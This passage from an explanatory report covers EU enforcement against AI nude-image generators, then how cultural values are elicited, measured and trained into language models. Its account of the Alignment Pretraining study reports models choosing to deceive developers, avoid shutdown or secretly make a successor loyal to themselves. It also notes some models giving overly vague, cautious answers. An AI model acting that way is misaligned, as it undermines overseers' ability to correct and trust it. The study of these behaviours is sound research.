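Who enforces the rules depends on the product. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that run inside very large platforms, such as Grok on X, and systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most others, including small websites that sell fake nudes. EU countries had to appoint these authorities by August 2025, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't done so when the ban took effect. UA.News, citing Politico, adds that appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. The Commission could eventually take a country to court for failing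 to appoint an authority, but victims there would have nowhere to turn in the meantime.

On that first day, nine of the ten most visited "nudify" sites in the EU were still online, according to an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the news outlet Indicator. *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Green politicians who had campaigned for the ban, gives the details. The ten sites received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide.

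The researchers tested the sites with an AI-generated picture of a person, and none rejected it. Five produced a nude image free of charge. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick, but ticking a box can't establish whether the person in a photograph has agreed. Because the person in the test picture didn't exist, the test harmed nobody, but it also doesn't show how each site would respond to every real photograph.

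A count on the first day is little evidence of what the ban will eventually achieve, since no authority had yet had time to investigate and punish anyone under it. It does show that most of these sellers hadn't withdrawn from the European market voluntarily, although they had known the date for months. Closing all ten would still leave many others. Research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cited by 444, mapped 181 such sites, which together had over 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026.

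Sellers can be anonymous or based abroad, and those that lose one service can often move to another. beSpacific's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* quotes Indicator's earlier finding that legal action and platform moderation had shut down some sites, but that the trade as a whole had adapted.

However, these businesses depend on companies that regulators can find. All ten sites in the first-day analysis used Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted payment through companies such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. Businesses of this kind also advertise on large platforms. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools on Meta's platforms that year.

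The Commission has started to use this dependence. On the day the ban took effect, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps from spreading. Such a request can lead to a formal investigation, but Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* notes that it isn't a finding that a company has broken the law. Pressure on intermediaries probably offers the best chance of reducing the sites' reach, because an app store or payment company has far more to lose than an anonymous seller.

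### The pacing problem

Technology often changes faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". The Grok case seems to fit this description. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 without an explicit ban on such systems. Grok then made an estimated three million images in 11 days, and the ban began more than 11 months after the feature's release.

The EU has also delayed other parts of the AI Act. It postponed its main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment and education, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed those for AI in certain regulated products to August 2028. It delayed these rules partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

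Court cases can also take so long that the developer has replaced the model by the time a judge rules on it. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the High Court in London found a limited infringement of Getty's trade marks because older versions of the generator had reproduced its watermarks in some images.

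During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the model's training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. The court rejected Getty's claim that the model itself was an infringing copy, because the model's weights don't store the photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal that decision. Developers of newer models can still take the judgment into account, but it came too late to affect the design of the older ones.

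One reply to the pacing problem is that the threat of liability can change a product before anyone goes to court. A company that expects a penalty has a financial reason to prevent the harm. Let *F* be the penalty, *p*₀ the chance of paying it without a safeguard, and *p*₁ the chance with one. If the company considers only the penalty, a safeguard that costs *C* is worth adding when

*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *F*.

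Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of a fine from 5% to 1% (both percentages are invented). For the large company above, this reduces expected fines by 0.04 × €700 million, or €28 million. For the small website, the reduction is 0.04 × €70,000, or €2,800, and a safeguard that worked would destroy its business. The same law can therefore give a large company a strong reason to redesign its product while giving an anonymous seller almost none. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), similarly expects the ban to at least make large companies think harder about safeguards.

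X is a difficult case for this argument. It was a large company that had recently been fined and had a legal duty to assess new features, but it released the editing feature anyway. The threat of liability works only if a company thinks that enforcement is likely and that the penalty will outweigh the gains from an early release. The December fine concerned transparency, so X may not have taken it as a warning about images. No one has yet compared image generators before and after the new ban to measure whether it made them safer.

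The ban's wording also places duties on the provider before a system reaches the market. If an authority can show that a provider is marketing a generator without adequate safeguards, it doesn't have to wait for three million images to appear. The recitals compare a provider's safeguards with the state of the art, so the standard can rise without a new law, and a filter that is adequate in 2026 might not be in 2028.

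This is a good answer to the claim that law is always out of date, but only for harms that legislators have already named. For those harms, most of the delay is now in enforcement. A new kind of harm would still have to become visible and then go through the same political process. The Grok scandal probably made that process unusually quick, since the victims were easy to identify and few people defended the images. Gradual harm, such as thousands of business plans that each damage a little habitat, is less likely to produce a ban within a year.

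Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce rules against providers of general-purpose AI models, on which other companies build their products. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

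These powers let a regulator fix a problem in the model itself rather than in each app that uses it. The Commission has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report suspected violations by its provider. But the duties cover only a small part of what people might mean by a model's values. A model that usually recommends draining wetlands, or assumes that every business has a sole owner, would probably break none of them.

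### Remedies, sanctions and legitimacy

A fine can't undo the harm to someone whose image has already spread. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on the day the ban took effect that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough". Victims may also have to prove that they never consented. The researcher Soares cites on hijabs argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent instead. The regulation goes partway, since under its recitals, systems intended for making intimate images should collect reliable proof of consent from the person shown.

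The AI Act does little about private individuals. William Fry notes that it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers, so mostly national criminal law applies when a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate. Seck and Maier expect these laws to become more uniform in 2027, when an EU directive on violence against women will require every member state to criminalise making such images and then making them public.

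Published weights are even harder to regulate after release. According to the regulation's recitals, the corrective measures a provider can reasonably take depend on how it released the system, including whether it was open source. A provider can take down a website, but it can't recall copies of a model from thousands of private computers.

The law can still do things that a filter can't. Authorities can demand information from an unwilling company, fine it or order it to take a product off the market. Courts can award damages, and the regulation leaves in place existing national remedies for violations of privacy, dignity and image. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, sued for damages in 2024 over fake pornographic images of herself, according to Entrevue. A better filter might have prevented those images, but it couldn't have compensated her. A legal duty also remains until legislators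 or courts change it, whereas a developer can weaken its own policy at any time.

Law can also have a legitimacy that company policy lacks. In a democracy, people can vote out the legislators who made a rule, and courts can review how officials apply it. EDRi's complaint about procedure therefore matters even to people who support the ban, because legislators who bypass their own process weaken one of the main reasons for letting them decide.

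In the wetland example, if a model developer invented a rule against building within 50 metres of the water, it would be imposing on users in Ghana its own view of how much habitat matters. If Ghana's legislature made the rule, it would be much harder to accuse a business adviser that followed it of imposing foreign values. Legal alignment could also make the user more likely to hear about the permit before signing with a builder. But even perfect compliance would secure only what the rule requires. A plan to put the warehouse 51 metres from the water would need no permit under this rule, even if runoff from the site killed the reeds.

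## Deciding whose values count and measuring them in a model

If the Ghanaian bank wants its business adviser to do more than obey the 50-metre rule, it has to state what the adviser should aim for, in terms a developer can train toward and test. The law can supply part of this target, but the bank has to ask people for the rest. How it asks determines how much of what they value reaches the model.

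### Four forms of target

A survey distribution is the share of a population that gives each answer to a question. Suppose 60% of landowners say that relatives should approve a mortgage on family land, and 40% say that the owner may decide alone. A developer who uses this distribution as a target wants the model's answers to split the same way. This is easy to check, but the percentages don't show why people hold their views, and they give a popular view more weight even if it is harmful.

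Post-training usually targets preference ratings. A rater may prefer a plan that includes a family meeting because relatives' consent matters to her or because the plan is longer, and the training data look the same either way. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) adds that such training fits the average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise.

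Written principles, such as the constitutions behind some filters, are easy to read and amend. But Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that the wording of a principle doesn't settle how it should be interpreted. Suppose a student asks a model instructed to "be helpful" for answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving answers, and all three fit the instruction. People asked for principles may also reply with political slogans, which show whose side they are on but not what they care about.

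Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick" models of value, which are structured records of what people care about, why, and how it relates to their other values and to shared practices. One existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Asking people for their preferences would probably divide them over which option to recommend, and asking for their principles might produce "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The language model asks participants what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive. It counts a criterion as a value only if it is more than a means to something else.

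| Form of target | Example for the wetland adviser | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey distribution | Assume that relatives must approve in 60% of plans | Reasons; protection from harmful majority views |
| Preference ratings | Write the kind of plan that raters choose | Reasons; minority views, once developers average the ratings |
| Written principles | "Respect the family's role in decisions about land" | Consistent interpretation |
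| Thick model of value | Consider whether everyone who depends on the land has a say, because losing it would harm them too | Speed and simplicity; few working examples exist |

### The objection that preferences are not values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the idea that aligning an AI system with a person means satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible, and that aligning it with a group means satisfying the group's combined preferences as fully as possible. A preference shows what somebody chose, but not whether they were misinformed or under pressure. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that people may adapt their preferences to limited circumstances. For example, a farmer who has never been offered a fair loan may have stopped wanting one.

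Economists have suggested ways to correct preferences, such as leaving out choices people make while addicted or asking what they would choose if fully informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody then has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and preferences alone can't settle that. This is a good reply, but thick models need outside judgement too. On their account, "acquiring wealth" wouldn't count as a value, because money is only a means to other things. A family that has just lost a harvest might still want its adviser to concentrate on money. The advantage of a thick model is that the judgement is written down, so the family can dispute it.

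Preferences also have a practical advantage, since raters can compare thousands of answers without agreeing on a theory of value. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". For now, a developer with a deadline would probably combine ratings with written principles and use interviews to find what both miss.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a different objection, which also applies to survey targets. It argues that coherent, locally legitimate preferences can still seriously harm a society, and that negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. A district might sincerely agree to drain its wetland, and a model that matched local opinion would help it do so. The paper therefore calls for a non-negotiable minimum standard to come first, and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of actual human preferences.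 Deciding who sets that standard is difficult.

### Three ways to handle disagreement

A target must also specify what the model should do when people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism, which handle disagreement differently.

Under Overton pluralism, a model responds to a request *x* by presenting the whole set of reasonable answers, *W*(*x*). The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable. If asked who should own the business beside the wetland, the model would describe sole ownership, family ownership and perhaps a cooperative. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported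 one.

In steerable pluralism, the model receives a request and a perspective, and its answer has to be consistent with that perspective. If a user explains that her extended family holds land together, a plan for the land should reflect that arrangement. A broad label such as "Ghanaian" can lead the model to produce a stereotype. A developer also has to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt.

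Distributional pluralism means matching a population's distribution of answers. For every answer *y*, the model's probability should equal the share of the population *G* that would give it:

π(*y*|*x*) = share of *G* that answers *y*.

This suits a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for real respondents. It suits the bank badly, because if one landowner in ten would ignore the permit, one customer in ten would get a plan that leaves it out.

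The three kinds can conflict, and Sorensen and colleagues don't recommend using all three in every case. The bank's adviser probably needs to be steerable, and to present several reasonable options when the customer doesn't specify a perspective.

Post-training may reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with those of people in Japan and the United States. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 when two sets of answers have identical proportions and grows as they diverge. For the base version of Gemma, a Google model with seven billion weights, the distance was 0.33 from the Japanese answers and 0.36 from the American ones. After post-training, these distances rose to 0.51 and 0.52. For GPT-3, the changes were only 0.01 and 0.02. The American answers were 0.26 from the Japanese ones, closer than those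 of any model tested.

These models are now old, and the result doesn't show that post-training made their advice worse. The loss of variety described earlier increases the distance between their answers and those of a divided public, but a customer may want a model that answers consistently.

### From survey answers to a distance

Most attempts to measure a model's cultural values start from a questionnaire written for people. The two most common are the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics, and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, which has 24 questions, many of them about work.

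The researcher puts each question to the model with its answer scale, repeats it many times and averages the results. She then puts the model's averages and each country's on the same scale and adds up the gaps. This total is the cultural distance:

*D* = |*m*₁ − *c*₁| + |*m*₂ − *c*₂| + …,

where *m* is the model's score on each item and *c* is the country's.

One of Hofstede's questions is how important it is to have a job that family and friends respect, from 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (very little or none). Another is how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Subtracting 1 from an average, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100 converts it to a scale from 0 to 100. All the averages below are invented.

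| | Respected job | Fear of the boss | On the 0–100 scale | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3.0 | 2.6 | 50, 40 | – | – |
| Country B | 1.8 | 3.8 | 20, 70 | – | – |
| Model, no country named | 3.4 | 2.2 | 60, 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Model, told to answer as a person from B | 2.6 | 3.0 | 40, 50 | 20 | 40 |

By default, the model's answers are much closer to country A's than to country B's. Naming country B in the prompt halves the distance to B's answers, but the model's answers are still closer to A's.

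Real studies usually combine questions before they calculate a distance. Hofstede groups his into six dimensions. Power distance, for example, concerns how far people accept unequal power, and its formula is

power distance = 35(*m*₇ − *m*₂) + 25(*m*₂₀ − *m*₂₃) + constant,

where *m*₇ is the average answer to question 7. These weights magnify small changes. If rewording question 7 moves its average by half a point, the score moves by 17.5 points.

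Researchers often plot World Values Survey answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values. Researchers can plot a model's average answers on the same map to see which countries are nearby.

### An American accent

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2022) reports an early study of how a model handled other people's values. In 2021, before GPT-3's public release, a base version of the model summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. It presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, turned a feminist critique by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice, and recast a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as immigration control. The values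 in United Nations texts were better preserved, perhaps because the drafters had already negotiated the wording across cultures.

English made up more than 93% of GPT-3's training data, which is a plausible cause. But the study was exploratory and used selected texts, so it can't show how often such changes occurred.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured cultural bias in five GPT models by comparing them with national survey data. According to the summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), all five were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

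In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (December 2025), Luther and Brown extended the comparison to eight models from five companies. They asked each model Hofstede's 24 questions, used 50 responses per question and compared the resulting scores with those of six countries. They then repeated the survey with a system prompt that told the model it was an average person from one of those countries.

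Each total below is the sum of the gaps for all eight models on all six dimensions. Dividing it by 48 gives the average gap per dimension, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

| Country | Total, no country named | Total, country named | Average gap, no country named | Average gap, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,027.74 | 892.13 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Iran | 1,128.68 | 1,168.59 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
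| India | 1,275.93 | 991.45 | 26.6 | 20.7 |
| France | 1,310.12 | 1,488.70 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Japan | 1,675.41 | 1,355.34 | 34.9 | 28.2 |
| China | 1,676.56 | 1,387.84 | 34.9 | 28.9 |

When no country was named, five of the eight models matched the United States most closely. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large to Japan. The two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were further from China than any of the others, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to its model's answers.

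Naming a country in the prompt reduced the average gap for four of the six countries. It widened the gap for France, and all eight models were closer to the United States than to France when told to answer as French people. Both DeepSeek models moved away from the United States when told to answer as Americans. The bank therefore couldn't assume that such a prompt had worked without testing it.

The American lead is smaller than the study's title suggests. The United States' average gap of 21.4 points isn't close, and Iran's was only about two points larger. The "no country" prompt also told the model to answer as "an average person", which may have changed its default stance. To centre the scale, Luther and Brown add a constant to each model's score on every dimension, including 86.65 points for uncertainty avoidance. The countries' published scores aren't shifted, so a different constant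 would change every distance and might change the ranking.

### When the question changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether results like these reflect the model or the questionnaire. They put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

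They also asked the models to judge pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. So did changing the model's assigned role among hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. The results for power distance barely changed in most of these tests.

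A match on one dimension was also weak evidence of a match on the others. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries using only one or two of the six dimensions, the groups resembled those based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of human answers, so this is a problem with short questionnaires in general.

Prompts that named a country also failed to produce humanlike answers. The average distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between the answers of people from different countries. Automatic prompt optimisation reduced this ratio to 1.94.

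In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. In the original study, the model had to choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they forced a choice, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

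The neutral answer doesn't prove that the model treats the countries equally in other tasks. Post-training can teach a model to give neutral answers, as the WildChat experiment described earlier showed, and a forced choice might expose a tendency that neutral answers hide. But results from one question format aren't enough to support a claim about "deeply ingrained biases".

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), one of several replies to Khan and colleagues, again found that models cluster toward Western, self-expressive positions on the map. But it agrees that the models' exact coordinates are less certain than they look, because reliability varies greatly between models and between questions. The broad tilt therefore has better support than any claim that a model is closer to Denmark than to Sweden.

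Another reply is that some of the instability might shrink with repeated sampling. Khan and colleagues ran their main experiments at a setting that makes a model pick its most probable answer almost every time. If the probability of "agree" falls from 51% to 49%, the recorded answer can then flip, although the model's tendency has hardly changed. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that this setting gives systematically wrong estimates of alignment, and that one common measure needs about 100 samples to become stable. The low-randomness setting wouldn't explain the effect of the neutral option, though, because Khan and colleagues tested that at a more random setting.

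They recommend that researchers publish their plans before running an experiment and try to disprove their own results. They don't claim that surveys of models are fundamentally invalid.

### Telling a stable value from an artefact

A result is more likely to reflect the model if it stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter. A tester can reverse the options, paraphrase the question, add or remove a neutral choice, and translate everything into another language. Even a small change of wording can alter the answer. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reports that an early Google model gave divergent answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Johnson's own benchmark averages over sets of paraphrases for this reason.

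The tester then compares the variation between formats with the difference she wants to report. Suppose in the worked example the distance to country A ranges from 12 to 28 across formats, and the distance to B from 72 to 88. The model is closer to A in every format, so that conclusion is fairly safe. But if a third country is 25 points away on average, she can't tell from the test whether the model is closer to it or to A.

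Questionnaires written for people can also fail in ways that averaging won't fix. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and cites refusal rates near 30%. A tester who drops the refusals has results only for the questions the model answered.

A small distance can also be misleading. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) asked models to represent many countries and found that their answers clustered near the middle of most scales. A model will then appear accurate for any country whose real score is near the middle, even if it has learned nothing about that country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports a similar compression across about 90 societies. A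 good test therefore also checks whether the model's answers differ between countries as much as the real scores do.

Finally, steady survey answers may not predict what a model does for a user. *GYROval* (2026) notes that a model's answers to questions about one value tend to agree, but that this consistency weakens on everyday requests. The survey's wording may reveal what it is testing and prompt a socially acceptable reply. Decisions in short scenarios may be steadier. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording produced variation of 9.3% on a values questionnaire and 2.5% on scenarios. The bank could test its adviser more directly by requesting 100 business plans and counting how many include consulting the family.

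### Why a national average is not a culture

If half of a country's people answer 1 to a question and half answer 5, the average is 3. A model that always answers 3 then has a cultural distance of zero, although nobody in the country gave that answer. For this reason, Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers.

A model can match the distribution of people's answers to each question and still stereotype them. For example, it might give answers about land ownership and religion in the right proportions, but combine them in ways that real people rarely do. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* found that models sometimes matched human averages on single questions, while their answers across questions followed a simpler and more "principled" pattern than people's. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that tests of group averages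 can't show whether a model has preserved the differences between individuals or reduced everyone to one typical member.

Some countries also contain several cultures. Land might pass through the mother's family in one region and the father's in another. An adviser that follows the national average would be wrong in at least one of those regions. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) therefore separates countries whose people share one broad consensus from those with several. The type of country affected its results more than the wording of the prompt did.

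Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object to using nationality and survey items as proxies for culture. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a wink and a twitch, which are the same movement of the eyelid, though only the wink communicates something. Similarly, a plan that schedules a family meeting could show respect for the elders or treat their consent as a formality, and a survey score wouldn't distinguish the two. They conclude that cultural alignment is a property of particular interactions, and that testers should study how people from the relevant community use and interpret a model's answers.

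This kind of research is slow, and its results are hard to compare across dozens of models. National surveys are much better for detecting a broad tilt toward American values, which is still worth knowing about. To find out whether its adviser suits customers near the wetland, the bank would have to show them several plans and ask which they would use and why. Customers in the next district might answer differently.

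## Training values into a model

Once the bank knows what its customers want from a plan, it could put their wishes in a system prompt. Training is more lasting because it changes the model's weights, and so can affect answers to requests that nobody foresaw. A developer can choose or write the text for pre-training, fine-tune on example answers, reward preferred answers, or train the model on written principles. With a model whose weights are published, the bank could do any of these except choose the pre-training text.

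### Writing values into the pre-training text

Aydin and colleagues propose using training text that teaches values from the first token. They call this "model raising", by analogy with bringing up a child. They expect that if the same text taught both skills and values, it would be much harder to remove the values and keep the skills.

One proposal is to rewrite the training text so that a single first-person narrator presents every document. Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, he might say that he is reading the novel today. This would give the model one default character instead of a mixture of the characters of everyone who wrote the training text. Facts would be presented through experiences and relationships, so an encyclopedia entry on forestry might become a conversation in which a grandfather explains how to manage a forest and why it deserves care. The model would also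 learn simple definitions of honesty long before it encountered ethical dilemmas in journalism or law.

Nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, so existing models would have to do it. Aydin and colleagues accept that their criticism of superficial values also applies to these "teacher" models, but argue that a teacher behaves well as long as nobody tries to manipulate it, and that the student model would learn the teacher's values more deeply. But the student would presumably also learn the teacher's cultural assumptions more deeply, including any American bias.

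They also concede that a model trained this way might not switch roles easily. That is a serious drawback for a model that must serve many cultures, because whatever stops an attacker from removing a value could also stop a Ghanaian university from changing one. They answer that a product anyone can redirect isn't worth much, and that an ordinary base model isn't neutral anyway. This argument is more convincing for honesty than for assumptions about who should own family land.

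No one has yet trained a model on a fully rewritten corpus, but two experiments from 2026 test parts of the idea. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text without most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

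The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows the share of "misaligned" choices, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered only the first group of scenarios.

| Pre-training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
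|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. This may be because the added documents often describe an AI system that considers the harmful option and rejects it, while the filtered text contained few such decisions, good or bad.

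Much of the difference remained after post-training. All four models were post-trained on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This supports Aydin and colleagues' claim that pre-training has a lasting effect.

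The results from Tice and colleagues give less support to their claim that values must be there from the first token. They also trained a model with the good documents added only in the last 1% of the base model's training. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without retraining from scratch, which matters because each full run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

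The good documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers ran each version only once, on small models, and choosing between two written actions is very different from real behaviour. The experiment also concerned values that nearly every developer wants, so it doesn't show that pre-training could teach a contested cultural value equally well.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested a more specific value, compassion for animals. They trained two copies of an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 that could already follow instructions. The first was trained on about 2,500 machine-written documents in the style of institutional reports. These presented animal welfare as a normal part of competent decision-making, but contained no instructions to care about animals. The second was trained on a similar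 number of questions with compassionate answers.

On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the copy trained on documents scored 77% and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40%. But the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so the gap may have little to do with their format. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also both wrote the documents and graded the test, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own writing.

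The advantage didn't last. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they added their documents after the model had learned to follow instructions. The amount of data could also explain the difference, since even the smallest set of documents in *Alignment Pretraining* had about 500 million tokens, roughly 100 times as many as the animal documents. Neither experiment separates the two explanations. A developer who adds values this way would have to check whether they survive later training.

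More encouragingly, training on the animal documents made the model's answers more compassionate toward people than those of a model trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. This difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning. So a value learned from text about one subject can spread to another, whether or not the developer wants it to.

### Fine-tuning on example answers

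An early experiment at OpenAI suggested that a developer could change a model's values with very few examples. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down the position a model should take on each (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, 2021). On human characteristics, for example, the model was to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.

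They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy of the questions were on broad subjects such as history and technology, and only ten targeted the model's known weaknesses. One of these was about what makes a person beautiful, and the writer answered that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. Human raters scored how well each answer matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models did significantly better than the originals, and the largest models improved most. On most tests of ability, the largest fine-tuned model scored within 1% of the original. Control models fine-tuned on extracts from books and Wikipedia became somewhat less toxic but improved less, so well-written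 training text alone didn't explain the result.

Some biases persisted in a different form after fine-tuning. The original models often described women with words about motherhood or anatomy. The fine-tuned models more often used personality words such as "independent", but also "tomboy". For Muslims, the largest model's most typical word changed from "brotherhood", a reference to Islamism, to "heterosexual", while some smaller models still produced words related to terrorism.

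Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that their positions came from an American viewpoint, shaped by US and human rights law. They hoped that others would write sets of examples for their own societies. Eighty answers are few enough that the Ghanaian bank could try this, but a model from 2021 had far less post-training than a current one and may have been easier to steer.

Examples can also teach values that nobody chose. The WildChat and Alpaca datasets described earlier are meant to teach models to follow instructions, but Bhatia and colleagues found that 72.3% of the relevant WildChat answers they sampled were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers supported whatever the topic was. Models picked up these tendencies quickly. The smallest Llama model's neutrality on immigration came close to its peak within the first 9% of training on WildChat. A developer who fine-tunes a model on customer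 service transcripts is therefore probably also teaching it a stance on some other topics.

Several groups have fine-tuned models on cultural material. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *AlignCultura*, compared two such models, CultureLLM and CulturePark, with five that had no special cultural training. They built a set of 1,500 English questions and answers, sorted by a UNESCO classification of cultural activities. One question is whether a family should serve alcohol at all its gatherings. A better answer explains that practice depends on religion, culture and personal preference, instead of giving one rule for everyone.

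The researchers counted answers that stereotyped a culture, treated it as uniform, applied its norms in the wrong context, or were too vague to be useful. At least one of these failures appeared in 36% of CulturePark's answers, 41% of CultureLLM's, and 50% to 58% of the other five models' answers. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, was too vague in 20% of its answers, compared with 13% for CulturePark. This suggests that cultural training may reduce excessive caution as well as stereotyping.

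The comparison doesn't prove that cultural training caused the difference, because the models come from different research groups and may differ in other ways. Two large commercial models did as well without cultural training. On a combined score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with a maximum of about 67, CulturePark got 49.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.1 and Claude 3 Opus 50.3. For many purposes, a stronger general model might help the bank as much as a small one with cultural training.

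The questions also cover culture unevenly. About half concern festivals, while opera and musical instruments have one question each. GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers and another model checked them, so the test mostly measures how well answers match language models' standards for respectful advice.

A developer could also turn a survey directly into training data. The research project *Value Alignment* uses a method called "Survey-to-Behavior", which fine-tunes models on answers to a values questionnaire so that they follow a chosen profile, such as one based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. A model's survey answers can be a poor guide to its advice, so a core question for the project is whether the profile also appears in tasks that don't resemble the questionnaire.

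### Optimising for preferences

In the most common form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which of two answers people will choose by giving each answer a numerical reward. For rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ is the same function as in the formula for probes.

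The developer then trains the main model to maximise

E[*r*(*x*,*y*)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀).

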